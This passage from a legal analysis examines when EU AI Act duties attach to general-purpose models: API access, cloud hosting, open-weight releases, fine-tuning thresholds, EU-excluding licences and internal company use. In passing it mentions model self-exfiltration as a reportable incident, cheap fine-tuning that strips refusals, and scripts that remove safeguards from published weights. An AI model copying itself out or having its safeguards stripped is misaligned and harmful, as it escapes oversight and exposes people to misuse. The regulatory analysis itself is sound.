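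The rule can also work against a developer. If Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5 came from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model. Selling Fable 5 in the Union would then place that model on the market, no matter how tightly Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.

Customers can change a hosted model too, by fine-tuning it through the API. The Commission says that who made the modification must be assessed case by case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor. API customers don't control the weights, which suggests that the developer usually remains the provider.

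### A cloud company hosting someone else's model

The argument that nothing has changed hands is much weaker when a cloud company hosts the model, because the host receives a copy of the weights so that it can sell access to them. This looks like supply "for distribution".

A developer normally remains the provider when another company hosts its model. Under the Commission's guidelines, this is true of a developer that uploads its model to a third-party online repository, and the same reasoning fits a cloud host. For example, Microsoft offers Claude Fable 5 as an optional preview in its Copilot assistant. Customers use the model under Anthropic's name and commercial terms, according to Microsoft's *Manage preview AI models*. Microsoft has no duties as a distributor of the model, because the Act has no distributor role for general-purpose models. It may have duties as the provider of Copilot,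 which is an AI system.

If a host sold the model under its own brand, it would be harder to say which company is the provider, because neither would clearly meet the whole definition. The developer could argue that its name appears nowhere on the market, and the host could argue that it only rents out somebody else's work. For high-risk AI systems, Article 25 settles this by treating a company that puts its own name on the system as the provider, but the Act has no equivalent for models. The Commission would probably pursue the developer, since its guidelines treat whoever first makes a model available to another business on the Union market as the provider. The developer's best reply would be that this test leaves out the words "under its own name or trademark", which are in the Act's definition.

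## Is a model "placed on the market" when its weights are published?

A company that uploads the weights of a general-purpose model to a public repository has almost certainly placed the model on the market. The taxi argument against covering API access fails here, because everyone who downloads the weights gets a copy of the model.

A model can be placed on the market even if the download is free. Article 3(10) expressly covers supply free of charge, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a first upload to "a public catalogue, hub, or repository" as an example. Because the example is the upload itself, the rule apparently applies even if nobody ever downloads the files. Bell escaped conviction because putting a knife in the window was not yet an offer, whereas a developer that puts weights in a public repository has already done what the Commission's example describes.

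If the developer was already selling API access, the model is already on the market, and under the Commission's approach publishing the weights doesn't place it there again. That seems odd, since publication is the one step the developer can't undo. It matters less for models with systemic risk, because the Commission expects their providers to carry out fuller risk assessments before "key decisions in the lifecycle of the model", and publishing the weights is surely one such decision.

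The developer remains the provider, as it does when a cloud company hosts its model, so Hugging Face doesn't take on a provider's duties for the models it stores.

The question is harder to answer for joint projects. In the *Getty* case, Stability AI was not responsible for the downloads of the first Stable Diffusion models, because a university group had uploaded them. The AI Act's definition of a provider is wider, since it includes a company that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name. The Commission says that when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator. But a company that pays for the training can still argue that it did not market the model if a university publishes it under the university's name alone.

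### When is a free release commercial?

In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says only that an open-source release "can constitute a placing on the market". This will usually depend on whether the developer was engaged in a commercial activity.

Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) calls the limits of that phrase "a somewhat open question". The guide suggests looking at recital 18 of the Cyber Resilience Act, under which supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer doesn't monetise it. If the same were true of AI models, most free releases would fall outside the AI Act.

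The AI Act's rule for open-source models implies that releasing a model without monetising it can be a commercial activity. Article 53(2) excuses providers of open-source models from some duties, and the Commission applies it only to models that the provider doesn't monetise. A developer is a provider only if it places the model on the market, which requires a commercial activity. So if an unmonetised release were never commercial, Article 53(2) would excuse developers who had no duties to begin with.

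Some unmonetised releases must therefore be commercial. A regulator would identify them using the *Blue Guide*'s factors, such as how regularly the product is supplied, the nature of the product and the supplier's intentions.

A company whose business is developing AI has little basis for arguing that publishing a model's weights is not a commercial activity. It releases models regularly, businesses can use them, and it usually hopes to gain something, such as customers for its paid API or developers who build on its model instead of a rival's. A company in another line of work that publishes a single model as a side project has a stronger argument, but it is still acting in a business setting.

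A university laboratory that publishes a model alongside a research paper can defend itself by arguing that the release wasn't commercial, or by relying on Article 2(6), which exempts models from the Act if their sole purpose is scientific research. Hugging Face reads Article 2(6) as covering development "primarily aimed at" releasing a model as a scientific artifact. But "primarily" is a looser test than "sole", and a laboratory that lets any business use its weights will find it hard to show that research is the model's sole purpose.

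The laboratory could publish under a research-only licence instead. That would support its argument that the Act doesn't apply, but the Commission doesn't accept research-only licences as open-source. If the argument failed, the laboratory would have to produce the documentation from which Article 53(2) would otherwise have exempted it.

The Commission has indirectly helped some academics. Its guidelines treat training compute, measured in floating-point operations, as a sign of whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission raised the threshold from 10²² operations in the draft to 10²³ after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". The change doesn't help universities that train models above the new threshold.

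A non-profit may also be a provider. Hugging Face's table of examples lists OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, among the models whose providers still have some duties, so even open-source advocates assume this of a non-profit that publishes a series of models for general use. A charity that publishes one model and then moves on to other work has a much stronger case that it isn't a provider.

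Hobbyists who supply models only occasionally are not normally treated as placing them on the market. Few could afford to train a model with 10²³ operations, so the question usually arises when they adapt someone else's. A hobbyist who charges subscribers for early access to new versions would start to look like a business.

A thief might copy a company's weights and post them online. The thief didn't develop the model, so he isn't its provider, even if he sells copies. The company did develop it, but didn't supply those copies to anyone. If the company had never offered the model in the Union, the model could be on thousands of computers there without anyone having placed it on the market.

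If the stolen model has systemic risk and was already on sale through an API, its provider must protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Commission counts the theft of weights as an incident, as well as "(self-)exfiltration", in which the model copies itself out. The thief may have broken laws on hacking or trade secrets, but nothing in the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies to him.

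These are predictions, since no court or regulator appears to have applied the factors to a model. Software developers have been arguing about the same phrase under the Cyber Resilience Act. In January 2025, the Eclipse Foundation mailing-list message *A more positive take on CRA FAQs and flowcharts* quoted a complaint about the "brokenness" of the criteria. According to the UK government's guide *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety*, the general law on consumer products uses the same criteria, so the first useful ruling could well be about an ordinary product such as home-made toys.

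### An exempt developer is still a provider

A developer whose release isn't commercial has not placed the model on the market, so it has none of a provider's duties, whatever the model's licence says. The open-source exemption covers developers that have placed a model on the market, and it excuses them from only some of those duties. People often confuse the two cases, and an exempt company that thinks it has no duties could be fined for lacking a copyright policy.

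Article 53(2) lifts the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty of providers outside the Union to appoint a representative in the Union. Neither exemption applies if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
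| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Representative in the Union, for foreign providers | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | Does not arise | Applies |

In August 2025, Hugging Face knew of no model that belonged in the right-hand column. That may change, because leading open-weight models are now only months behind the best proprietary ones.

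The difference between being exempt and being outside the Act is greatest for the most capable models. A company that publishes one under an open-source licence loses the exemption and has every duty in the table, while a non-profit that could show the same release wasn't commercial would have none of them. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but a recital can't remove a condition that Article 3(10) imposes.

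**The licence.** To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission gives examples of licence terms that disqualify a release:

- limiting the model to research or non-commercial use
- forbidding people to redistribute it
- requiring a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
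- requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Many open-weight models therefore don't qualify. Hugging Face counts Meta's Llama 3-8B among them because of its licence, so Meta has the same documentation duties for it as for a closed model.

The final guidelines allow more restrictions on users than the AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.) The draft let a licence impose only two conditions on users: crediting the developer and keeping the same or similar terms when passing the model on. The final version also accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they don't single out particular groups. A developer may also check who its users are before they download the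 model, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

To keep the exemption, the developer must not monetise the model, a term the Commission interprets broadly. It covers charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free, and hosting the model only on a site that carries paid advertisements. It also covers collecting personal data as a condition of access, unless the data is used only for the model's security. A company that requires an email address for downloads and then uses the addresses for marketing would probably lose the exemption.

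A company can profit from selling support or a premium version alongside its free open-source model and keep the exemption, provided that nobody has to buy anything to use the free model. Those sales, however, make it very hard to deny that the release was commercial.

### "Released" and "placed on the market"

The Act has a separate rule for AI systems, which are working applications and not just models. Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems "released under free and open-source licences" unless somebody places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or as systems that fall under Article 5 or 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 requires disclosures, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

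The exemption is close to circular. The Act doesn't define "released". If releasing a system is a way of placing it on the market, a high-risk system loses the exemption as soon as it qualifies for it. If releasing is something different, then release alone doesn't place the system on the market, and its developer may not have needed an exemption.

Under the Act, a single upload can mean that a model is both "released" and "placed on the market". Article 53(2) refers to "providers" of models that are "released" under open-source licences, and nobody can be the provider of a model without placing it on the market. A lawyer in the tradition of *Fisher v Bell* would argue that the two terms differ, because different words usually mean different things. The drafters used "released" in one place and "placed on the market" in another, and in Article 25(4), which deals with suppliers of components,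 they wrote of "making accessible to the public" under an open-source licence.

If a software company commercially releases an open-source tool for screening job applicants, which is a high-risk use, it has placed a high-risk system on the market and Article 2(12) doesn't exempt it. A hobbyist who releases the same tool hasn't placed it on the market. Suppose an employer then downloads the hobbyist's version and uses it on real applicants. Read literally, Article 2(12) might exempt the employer as well, because nobody has placed the tool on the market as a high-risk system. A regulator would probably answer that the employer put it into service for its own use. That answer is open to challenge, because "putting into service" means supplying a system, and the employer only downloaded one.

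The exemption removes very little for systems that are not high-risk and don't fall under Article 5 or 50, because the Act imposes almost no duties on their developers. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group. Almost the only duty the exemption lifts for them is Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI.

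*The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, calls the Act's open-source exception "surprisingly limited". Kazeeva, a researcher at a software centre in Austria, objects that the Act doesn't precisely define the systems it exempts, and thinks its provisions undermine the concept of open source. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, also describes the Act's idea of open source as narrow.

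### Are the exemptions too generous?

Open-source groups are happier with the rules for models. According to MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025), the Linux Foundation and Mozilla co-wrote the Hugging Face guide, which presents the exemptions as removing duties that would be "redundant or impractical for openly shared models". Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also welcomes the exemptions but warns that they "are not blank cheques". These organisations host or promote open-source work, so they have an interest in not scaring developers away.

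Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, warns that too broad an exemption could leave powerful models unregulated because they have permissive licences, while one that is too narrow could deter useful openness. He justifies the relaxed duties on the grounds that the developer loses control once a model is "in the wild", which makes it impractical to hold the developer to some obligations.

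Loss of control is a poor explanation for why Article 53(2) lifts the duties it does. A developer can write technical documentation before it uploads the model, while it still has full control. If anything, a developer that can't fix its model after release has more reason to record how it tested the model beforehand.

The Commission gives a better explanation. It says that open releases help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, the architecture and the information on use already makes the model transparent. It admits that weights reveal little about the training data, which is why open-source providers must still publish a summary of that data. But weights don't reveal how the developer tested the model either, and Article 53(2) exempts these providers from documenting the testing process and its results. Advocates can fairly reply that anyone can download an open model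 and test it more thoroughly than they could test a closed one.

### Re-uploaders and fine-tuners

Repositories contain many copies and adaptations of other people's models. Someone who downloads a model and uploads the same files elsewhere is making it available in the ordinary sense. But the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply only to providers, and a re-uploader isn't a provider because it hasn't developed anything. A mirror site that earns advertising money from copied weights therefore has no duties under those rules. If it copied a complete AI system instead, it could be a distributor.

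Fine-tuning is a form of development, but the Commission treats fine-tuners as providers of the modified model only if they have significantly changed its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

If a model was trained with 3×10²⁴ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes the model with 5×10²³ operations has used a sixth of the original amount, so it doesn't become a provider.

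It helps to translate this into data. The AI Office's consultation paper gives a common approximation for the computation *C* needed to train a large language model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters in use and *D* is the number of training examples, which for text are tokens, or fragments of words. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3×10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning doesn't normally change *P*, so using a third of the original computation means training on about a third as much data, here more than 3 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large.

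If the fine-tuner doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²², unless the original has systemic risk. The same fine-tune, at 5×10²³, is then 15 times over the threshold, and the company becomes a provider. A fine-tuner therefore has a strong reason to estimate the original's computation. It can count the parameters in published weights, but the developer may never have said how much training data it used.

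The draft was much stricter, setting a fixed threshold of about 3×10²¹ operations for every fine-tuner. It also covered a case that the final guidelines seem to leave open. Suppose the original model took 9×10²⁴ operations to train, just below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and a fine-tuner adds 2×10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1×10²⁵. Under the draft, a fine-tuner who knew the original figure would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk, because otherwise nobody would have assessed those risks. Under the final test, the fine-tuner isn't a provider, because 2×10²⁴ is less than a third of 9×10²⁴. The Commission could still argue that the fine-tuner had significantly changed the model, since the one-third test is only indicative.

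Computation is also a poor measure of danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission's reasoning shifts responsibility to the fine-tuner only for changes too large to foresee, which implies that the original provider should have foreseen small changes like this. That makes sense for a company with a safety team, but it is less reassuring when the original model had no systemic risk, because its provider then had no duty to assess such risks.

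A fine-tuner whose changes exceed the threshold becomes the modified model's provider only if they place it on the market commercially. The documentation, copyright policy and training summary then need to cover only the modification, and the open-source exemption is available on the usual terms. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the fine-tuner takes on the full set of duties.

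### The ban on intimate and child abuse imagery

The July 2026 ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images shows how the EU legislature now thinks about open releases. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material and became applicable on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It uses the Act's usual verbs, and an open-source licence does not exempt a system from it because the ban is in Article 5.

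A supplier whose system isn't meant for such images can avoid the ban by having adequate safeguards. Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples, and some suit open releases better than others. A developer can remove abusive images from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, and both measures stay with the weights when people download them. Filters on prompts and outputs, or systems for detecting abuse, work only if whoever runs the model keeps them switched on.

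Under the recital, providers that keep "effective control", for instance through a web interface, may have to follow up and report misuse. When people get round the safeguards, any provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, for example through "open-source releases". The recital therefore relaxes what an open-source developer must do after release, but it contains no similar allowance for the safeguards the developer must build in beforehand.

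A provider isn't responsible for images that its system can produce only after a "significant technical modification", so much will depend on what counts as one. If someone can remove a safeguard from published weights in an afternoon with a free script, a regulator could say the modification isn't significant. A developer would reply that retraining a model is always a technical change.

The ban also has gaps like the one that helped Bell. It applies to AI systems, and recital 97 says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. Someone who uploads only the weights of a model for undressing people in photographs can argue that they haven't supplied a system. The ban would more clearly cover someone who turned those weights into an app.

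Even an app might fall outside the ban if a hobbyist gives it away to private individuals. The release isn't commercial, so it isn't placing on the market. Putting into service covers supply to a deployer, but someone who uses a system purely for personal purposes isn't a deployer. The regulator's best answer is that putting into service also includes the supplier's own use, so a hobbyist in the Union who tried the app before releasing it had already put it into service. That is a strained way to reach someone who has published an abuse tool. Criminal law may be simpler, and under recital 15 the ban doesn't prevent criminal prosecution.

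### Recalling what people have already downloaded

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The provider of a hosted model can comply simply by switching it off, but it isn't obvious what a provider that has published its model's weights would have to do.

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal is a measure aimed at stopping further supply, and recall is one aimed at getting the system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider can withdraw published weights by deleting the files from its own account, but it can't get back or disable the copies on other people's computers.

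The word "aimed" probably means that the provider doesn't have to remove every copy, which would be impossible. The provider would have to make a serious attempt, such as asking repositories to remove copies and warning known users, but it shouldn't be fined just because some copies survive. The new ban on intimate imagery supports this reading because it limits corrective measures to "reasonable" ones.

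Under these rules, the Commission can't act against most people who hold the other copies, because re-uploaders aren't providers. The provider may not be able to stop them either. To qualify for the open-source exemption, it had to give everyone the right to redistribute the model, and a mirror site can rely on that right. A restrictive licence would have given the provider better grounds for demanding removal, but also more paperwork. Authorities can still act against companies that build the recalled model into AI systems, since those companies have duties of their own.

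The Commission therefore has the most influence before the upload. If a developer already offers a model through an API in the Union, the Commission could use Article 93 to ask it to restrict supply, which would presumably include not publishing the weights. If the upload is the model's first release, the Commission has to rely on advance notice, which developers must give only for models with systemic risk. For any other model, the Commission may not learn of the release until the weights are public.

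## What if the developer excludes the EU or releases the model elsewhere?

A developer places a model on the market only if it makes the model available "on the Union market". The Act doesn't define that phrase, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers its meaning unclear. People in Europe can open almost any website, so a court has to distinguish a developer that supplies Europe from one that supplies other places through a website Europeans can also reach. The Court of Justice drew this distinction for ordinary goods in 2011.

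### Aiming at Europe

L'Oréal sued eBay over sales on its British site, including sales of cosmetics that L'Oréal had meant for North America. eBay also advertised listings for goods that were still in Hong Kong. It argued that a trade mark owner couldn't object while the goods were outside the EU and might never be sent there. The Court rejected this in *L'Oréal v eBay* (C-324/09, 2011, available in English on BAILII). EU trade mark law applies once an offer targets consumers in the EU, wherever the seller, the goods or the server are. Otherwise an online seller could avoid the law by keeping its stock abroad.

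The Court also held that a website doesn't target people in the Union merely because they can open it. Otherwise, the law would apply to sites plainly meant for customers elsewhere. National courts must weigh the evidence case by case, and a seller's statement of where it will send the goods is particularly important.

EU product law now uses the same test. According to slides by the European Commission (2024), the criteria in the 2016 edition of its Blue Guide were that a website targeted the Union and had an ordering and shipping system. The 2022 edition instead uses a legal presumption in Article 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Products "offered for sale online" count as made available if the offer targets end users in the Union, which it does when the seller directs its activities to a member state "by any means".

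Article 6 of the 2019 regulation probably doesn't apply to general-purpose models. Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems, but Article 94 applies only its rules on procedural rights to providers of models. Article 6 also concerns offers "for sale", the phrase on which Bell won his case, and a free download isn't for sale. A court would probably apply the targeting test to models anyway, because the reasoning in *L'Oréal* was about keeping EU law effective, which isn't specific to trade marks.

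The test is easy to apply to API access. A company that lets customers register with a European address and bills them in euros is supplying the Union market, even if its servers are in Oregon. In *Getty*, Stability AI's web application fell outside the copyright provisions because it ran on servers abroad and nobody had imported anything, but that argument wouldn't help a company supplying the Union market.

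It is harder to tell whether published weights are aimed at the EU. In its observations to the Court in the eBay case, the European Commission listed clues such as the currency of the prices, a contact address or telephone number, and after-sales service. A page offering a free download may have none of these. The licence is the closest equivalent to a delivery area, since a worldwide licence resembles a shop's promise to ship anywhere.

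A developer with European offices and customers will struggle to argue that it wasn't aiming at Europe. Meta's October 2026 release of Muse Spark Open looks like an easy case, because the Dutch firm Nebius is one of the platforms serving the model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). A small company in Seoul that publishes a model with instructions only in Korean has a much better argument that it wasn't aiming at Europe.

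### When someone else brings the model to Europe

Suppose another Korean company builds the Seoul developer's model into a homework app and sells the app in France. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the model as being on the Union market once the app is, and treats the developer as the model's provider. The developer can avoid this only if it has excluded distribution and use of the model on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including building the model into systems meant for the Union. In that case, the app company is the provider of both the model and the app.

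| Where the developer first supplies the model | What the other company does | Who is the model's provider, in the Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| To a company on the Union market | Builds it into a system | The developer |
| Outside the Union, with no clear exclusion | Sells the system in the Union | The developer |
| Outside the Union, with a clear exclusion | Sells the system in the Union | The company that built the system |
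| Outside the Union | Sells the system only outside the Union | Nobody, because the model isn't on the Union market |

Under the guidelines, a developer that never mentions Europe becomes a provider as soon as someone else takes its model into the Union, even though *L'Oréal* leaves a seller outside EU law if its website is merely accessible from there.

The articles reasonably support the first step, that the model is on the Union market when the app is. People using the app in France are using the model, and the app company supplies it to them commercially. Recital 97 is less helpful than it looks, because its sentence on this point covers a provider that builds "an own model into its own AI system", while the Commission's rule covers somebody else's system.

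It is harder to show that the Seoul developer is the provider. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops the model and places it on the market, but the app company took the model to France. The Commission's best argument comes from Article 3(10), cited in a footnote, which refers to supply "for distribution or use on the Union market". If the last four words describe the distribution or use rather than the place of supply, a supply in Seoul can count as long as it is for distribution in Europe. The *Blue Guide* supports this reading. Pistillo quotes its statement that supply counts only when "the product is intended for end use on the Union market". On this reading, an exclusion matters because a developer that forbids European use hasn't supplied the model for that use.

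But a developer that never thought about Europe didn't supply the model for use there either. The Commission in effect treats a developer's failure to prohibit use in the EU as an intention to supply the model there.

Unless the open-source exemption applies, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the Union before placing a model on the market. The Seoul developer can't reliably meet that deadline if the app company chooses the date without telling it. The developer might escape a fine, because Article 101 requires an intentional or negligent infringement, but it would still have broken the rule.

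The Commission's treatment of the app company is the weakest part of its position. That company neither developed the model nor had it developed, and it sells an app, not a model, under its own name. The Act already has a term for such a company. Under Article 3(68), a "downstream provider" is the provider of an AI *system* that integrates a model, which may come from another entity. Under ordinary product law, a company in the Union that brings in a foreign product would be an importer. The AI Act defines importers of AI systems but not of models, and the Commission seems to be using "provider" to cover the missing role.

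The Commission's stated reason is that it wants the Act's requirements to cover every general-purpose model that people use in the Union. That is a sensible aim, because otherwise two companies could together bring a model to Europe without either having to document it. But no article states such a rule, and Article 2(1)(a) is narrower, applying to providers that place models on the market. Noerr criticised the *Blue Guide* for this kind of stretching beyond the legal wording. If the Commission fined an app company as the model's provider, the company could cite *Könecke*, which requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and would have a good chance of winning.

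If the integrator lost, it would struggle to comply, because it would have to summarise training data it had never seen, and a developer that has excluded Europe has little reason to help. The Commission limits a fine-tuner's documentation duties to the modification, but the paragraph on integrators contains no such limit. Companies selling in Europe will therefore probably avoid models whose developers have excluded it.

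### Licences that exclude Europeans

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but not in the EU. Its spokesperson blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to RightsTech's *Meta won't release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024). When Llama 3.2 came out that September, Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded a clause in Meta's terms and a notice on Hugging Face that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, citing "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

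Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights in the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company may build a product on Llama 4, sell it in the EU and have developers in its EU office work on it. A French start-up competing with that company may not use the model itself.

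This clause doesn't meet the Commission's test, because it excludes European licensees but leaves the European market open and expressly permits the integration that a developer would have to forbid. (The wording dates from 2024, before the 2025 guidelines.) On the Commission's view, Meta becomes the provider of the multimodal Llama 4 models once a company from outside the EU sells a product containing them in the EU. If that happened before 2 August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. A developer that had kept an older model out of Europe until after 2 August 2025 wouldn't get that extra time.

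On 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model without the EU restriction. Its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's FAQ still lists the EU restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

The Chinese company MiniMax has gone further with its video generator, H3. A forum user, Shinku, quotes the licence for the weights in *People in the United States of America can't use this model* as defining the EU, the UK, South Korea and the United States as "Excluded Territories". MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes this to the complex and fast-changing regulation of video generation models. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, quotes another clause that forbids using the model or its outputs outside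 the permitted territory. An exclusion this broad looks clear and unequivocal.

Excluding the EU may not help MiniMax much, because Atlas Cloud also quotes the company describing its H3 API as "Globally available". If customers in the EU can buy API access, the model is on the EU market. Assuming that H3 is a general-purpose model, MiniMax is then its provider, however strictly it licenses the weights. MiniMax treats another model, M3, differently. For customers who want to deploy M3 in the EU, the company's *Transparency* page links to the training summary that the AI Act requires.

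A licence that excludes people because they live in the EU almost certainly fails the Commission's conditions for open-source licences. If the model reaches the Union market anyway, the developer would therefore lose the exemption from the documentation duties.

### If Europeans download the weights anyway

People in Europe can get around a block by using a VPN, and copies on other sites may not be blocked. If the developer has genuinely excluded Europe, these downloads probably don't place the model on the Union market. Under *L'Oréal*, being accessible from Europe isn't enough, and a developer that has tried to prevent access has an even stronger case.

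Each British download counted as an importation in *Getty*, but the AI Act's rules on models have no equivalent verb for bringing a model into the EU. A European who runs the weights for personal purposes has no duties under the Act. A business that uses them to build an application for its staff may have duties for that AI system. In the Commission's view, a company that sells a product built on them becomes the model's provider. It has probably also broken the licence.

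The Commission doesn't explain whether a clause in the licence is enough or whether the developer must also block downloads. "Clear and unequivocal" seems to describe a statement, so a developer can argue that a plainly worded clause is enough. But if its engineers help European customers install the model, the developer is directing its activities to the EU even if the licence excludes it. The case is more difficult when a developer sees that a large share of its downloads come from Germany and does nothing about it.

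### When only the output reaches Europe

MiniMax's ban on using outputs in Europe relates to a different part of the Act, Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers in third countries if someone uses their AI system's output in the Union.

According to Recital 22, the aim is to prevent circumvention. Suppose a German employer hires an Indian company to rank job applicants with an AI system. The system stays in India, and nobody places it on the Union market or puts it into service in the Union. But the employer uses the rankings in Germany, so the Act applies to both the Indian company and the system's provider.

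Read literally, Article 2(1)(c) covers a provider that had no idea its customer would send output to Europe. The recital is narrower, referring to output "intended to be used" in the Union. A court might use the recital to interpret the article more narrowly, but a recital can't contradict an article, and Article 2(1)(c) doesn't mention intention.

Article 2(1)(c) doesn't mention models, partly because of how the Act developed. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered only AI systems, already contained a version of the output rule. The chapter on general-purpose models came later, and the legislature added models only to point (a). The omission also fits the Act's definitions, in which an AI system generates outputs and a model is a component of a system.

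The drafters didn't always keep to that distinction, though. Article 2(6) exempts certain research on "AI systems or AI models, including their output", so they evidently could refer to a model's output when they wanted to. A developer could therefore argue that a court should respect the omission in Article 2(1)(c), much as Lord Parker relied on the statutes that said "exposing for sale".

Article 2(1)(c) doesn't apply to an American developer that supplies nothing to the Union, even if the Indian company's ranking system runs on its model. The Commission's rule on integrators doesn't cover that developer either, because the rule applies only when someone places the system on the Union market or puts it into service there. If the American developer had also built the ranking system, it would have duties for the system but not for the model.

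The same reasoning applies to Claude Mythos Preview if all its users were outside the EU. An American company that used the preview to fix its own software and then sold that software in Europe didn't build the model into the product. The fixes are arguably output that Europeans use, so the Act could cover the AI system that produced them. But a tool for finding bugs isn't obviously high-risk, so few duties would follow. The duties on systemic risk apply only to providers of models.

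## Does the AI Act reach a model used only inside the company that built it?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the market, and Article 2(1)(a) lists no other act for these models. If a court treated that list as closed, the rules would not cover a model that a company keeps only for its own staff. This is the hardest case in the Act for treating a list as closed, because the text strongly favours that reading, but it would exclude models that are often more capable than any on sale.

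Companies may use a model internally long before they release it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, as Pistillo notes. A model can also be riskier in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that staff may work with a version that complies with any request, and may let it modify experimental code or launch training runs. They also report that Anthropic's chief executive said AI writes about 90% of the company's code.

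### Four routes into the Act

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published a memorandum on internal use in December 2025 and revised it the following month. It sets out four ways in which the Act might apply:

1. A company that gives its staff an internal AI system puts the system into service, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union".
2. The company also places the system on the market, if that phrase covers making it available for use in the company's own business.
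3. A company in the Union that uses its own system is a deployer, because Article 3(4) defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their authority.
4. A company outside the Union falls under the Act if its staff in the Union use the output of a system that it runs abroad.

The first route is the most secure because the definition expressly mentions own use. It still requires use in the Union, and Pistillo considers it unclear how a court would interpret those words. If a Californian company gives a coding assistant to all its staff, including those in Dublin, it has probably put the assistant into service in the Union. It probably hasn't if only the Californian staff can use the assistant.

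The first, third and fourth routes apply only to AI systems. An internal system that writes code or runs experiments usually isn't high-risk, so the Act would apply to the company but require little of it. The duties to assess systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents apply to providers of models. To impose those duties, a regulator has to show that the company placed the model itself on the market.

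### Can a company market a model to itself?

Pistillo's second route could in principle cover models as well as systems. Article 3(10) refers to supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and a company that uses a model to run its business more efficiently is using it commercially. Pistillo points out that the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation defines the same phrase to include use in a trader's own business.

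Pistillo doubts that this is the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and notes that this reading would remove most of the difference between that phrase and "putting into service". Article 3(11) also refers to use "in the Union", whereas Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market". The deforestation regulation may even help the company, because its drafters stated that a trader's own use counted, while the AI Act's drafters did so only for "putting into service".

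The definition also requires a supply, which takes at least two persons in the Commission's account of product law. A corporate group might meet that condition. If an American parent lets its Irish subsidiary use a model over a network, one legal person gives another the same kind of access that an API customer gets. The group would reply that nothing has reached a market, and that EU competition law often treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single business. That reply is probably good enough, though a regulator looking for a supply could reasonably start with access of this kind.

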